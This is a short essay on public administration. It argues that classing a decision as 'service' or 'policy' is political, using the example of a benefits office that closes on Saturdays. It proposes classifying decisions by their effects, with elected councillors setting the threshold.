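Deciding what counts as service and what counts as policy is a political choice, because small practical decisions can determine who gets what. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 visitors a week, 100 of whom come on Saturday because they work on the other days. Saturdays are crowded, so only 65% of those visitors are satisfied, compared with 85% of the rest. The office closes on Saturdays, and its score rises from 83% to 85%. If 40 of the Saturday visitors cannot come at any other time and never claim, the change in opening hours has taken a benefit away from them, and voters had no say in it because it was classed as a service matter.

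One answer is to classify decisions by their effects instead of their subject. A change would count as policy if it altered who received money, permission or punishment. An office that closed on Saturdays would then have to compare the number of claims before and after the closure, and anyone could ask an independent body to reclassify the change. Shortening a form might also count as policy if the deleted question was the one that told people they qualified.

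That makes the line easier to challenge, but somebody still has to decide how large an effect must be before a decision goes to the council. In this example the closure shut out 4% of visitors, so the office manager would decide under a 5% threshold and the council would decide under a 3% threshold. With a threshold of zero, councillors would have to vote on even minor changes to forms. No threshold is neutral, so elected councillors should set it in public and reconsider it regularly. The office's managers should not set it, because they gain the most from calling a decision a matter of service.
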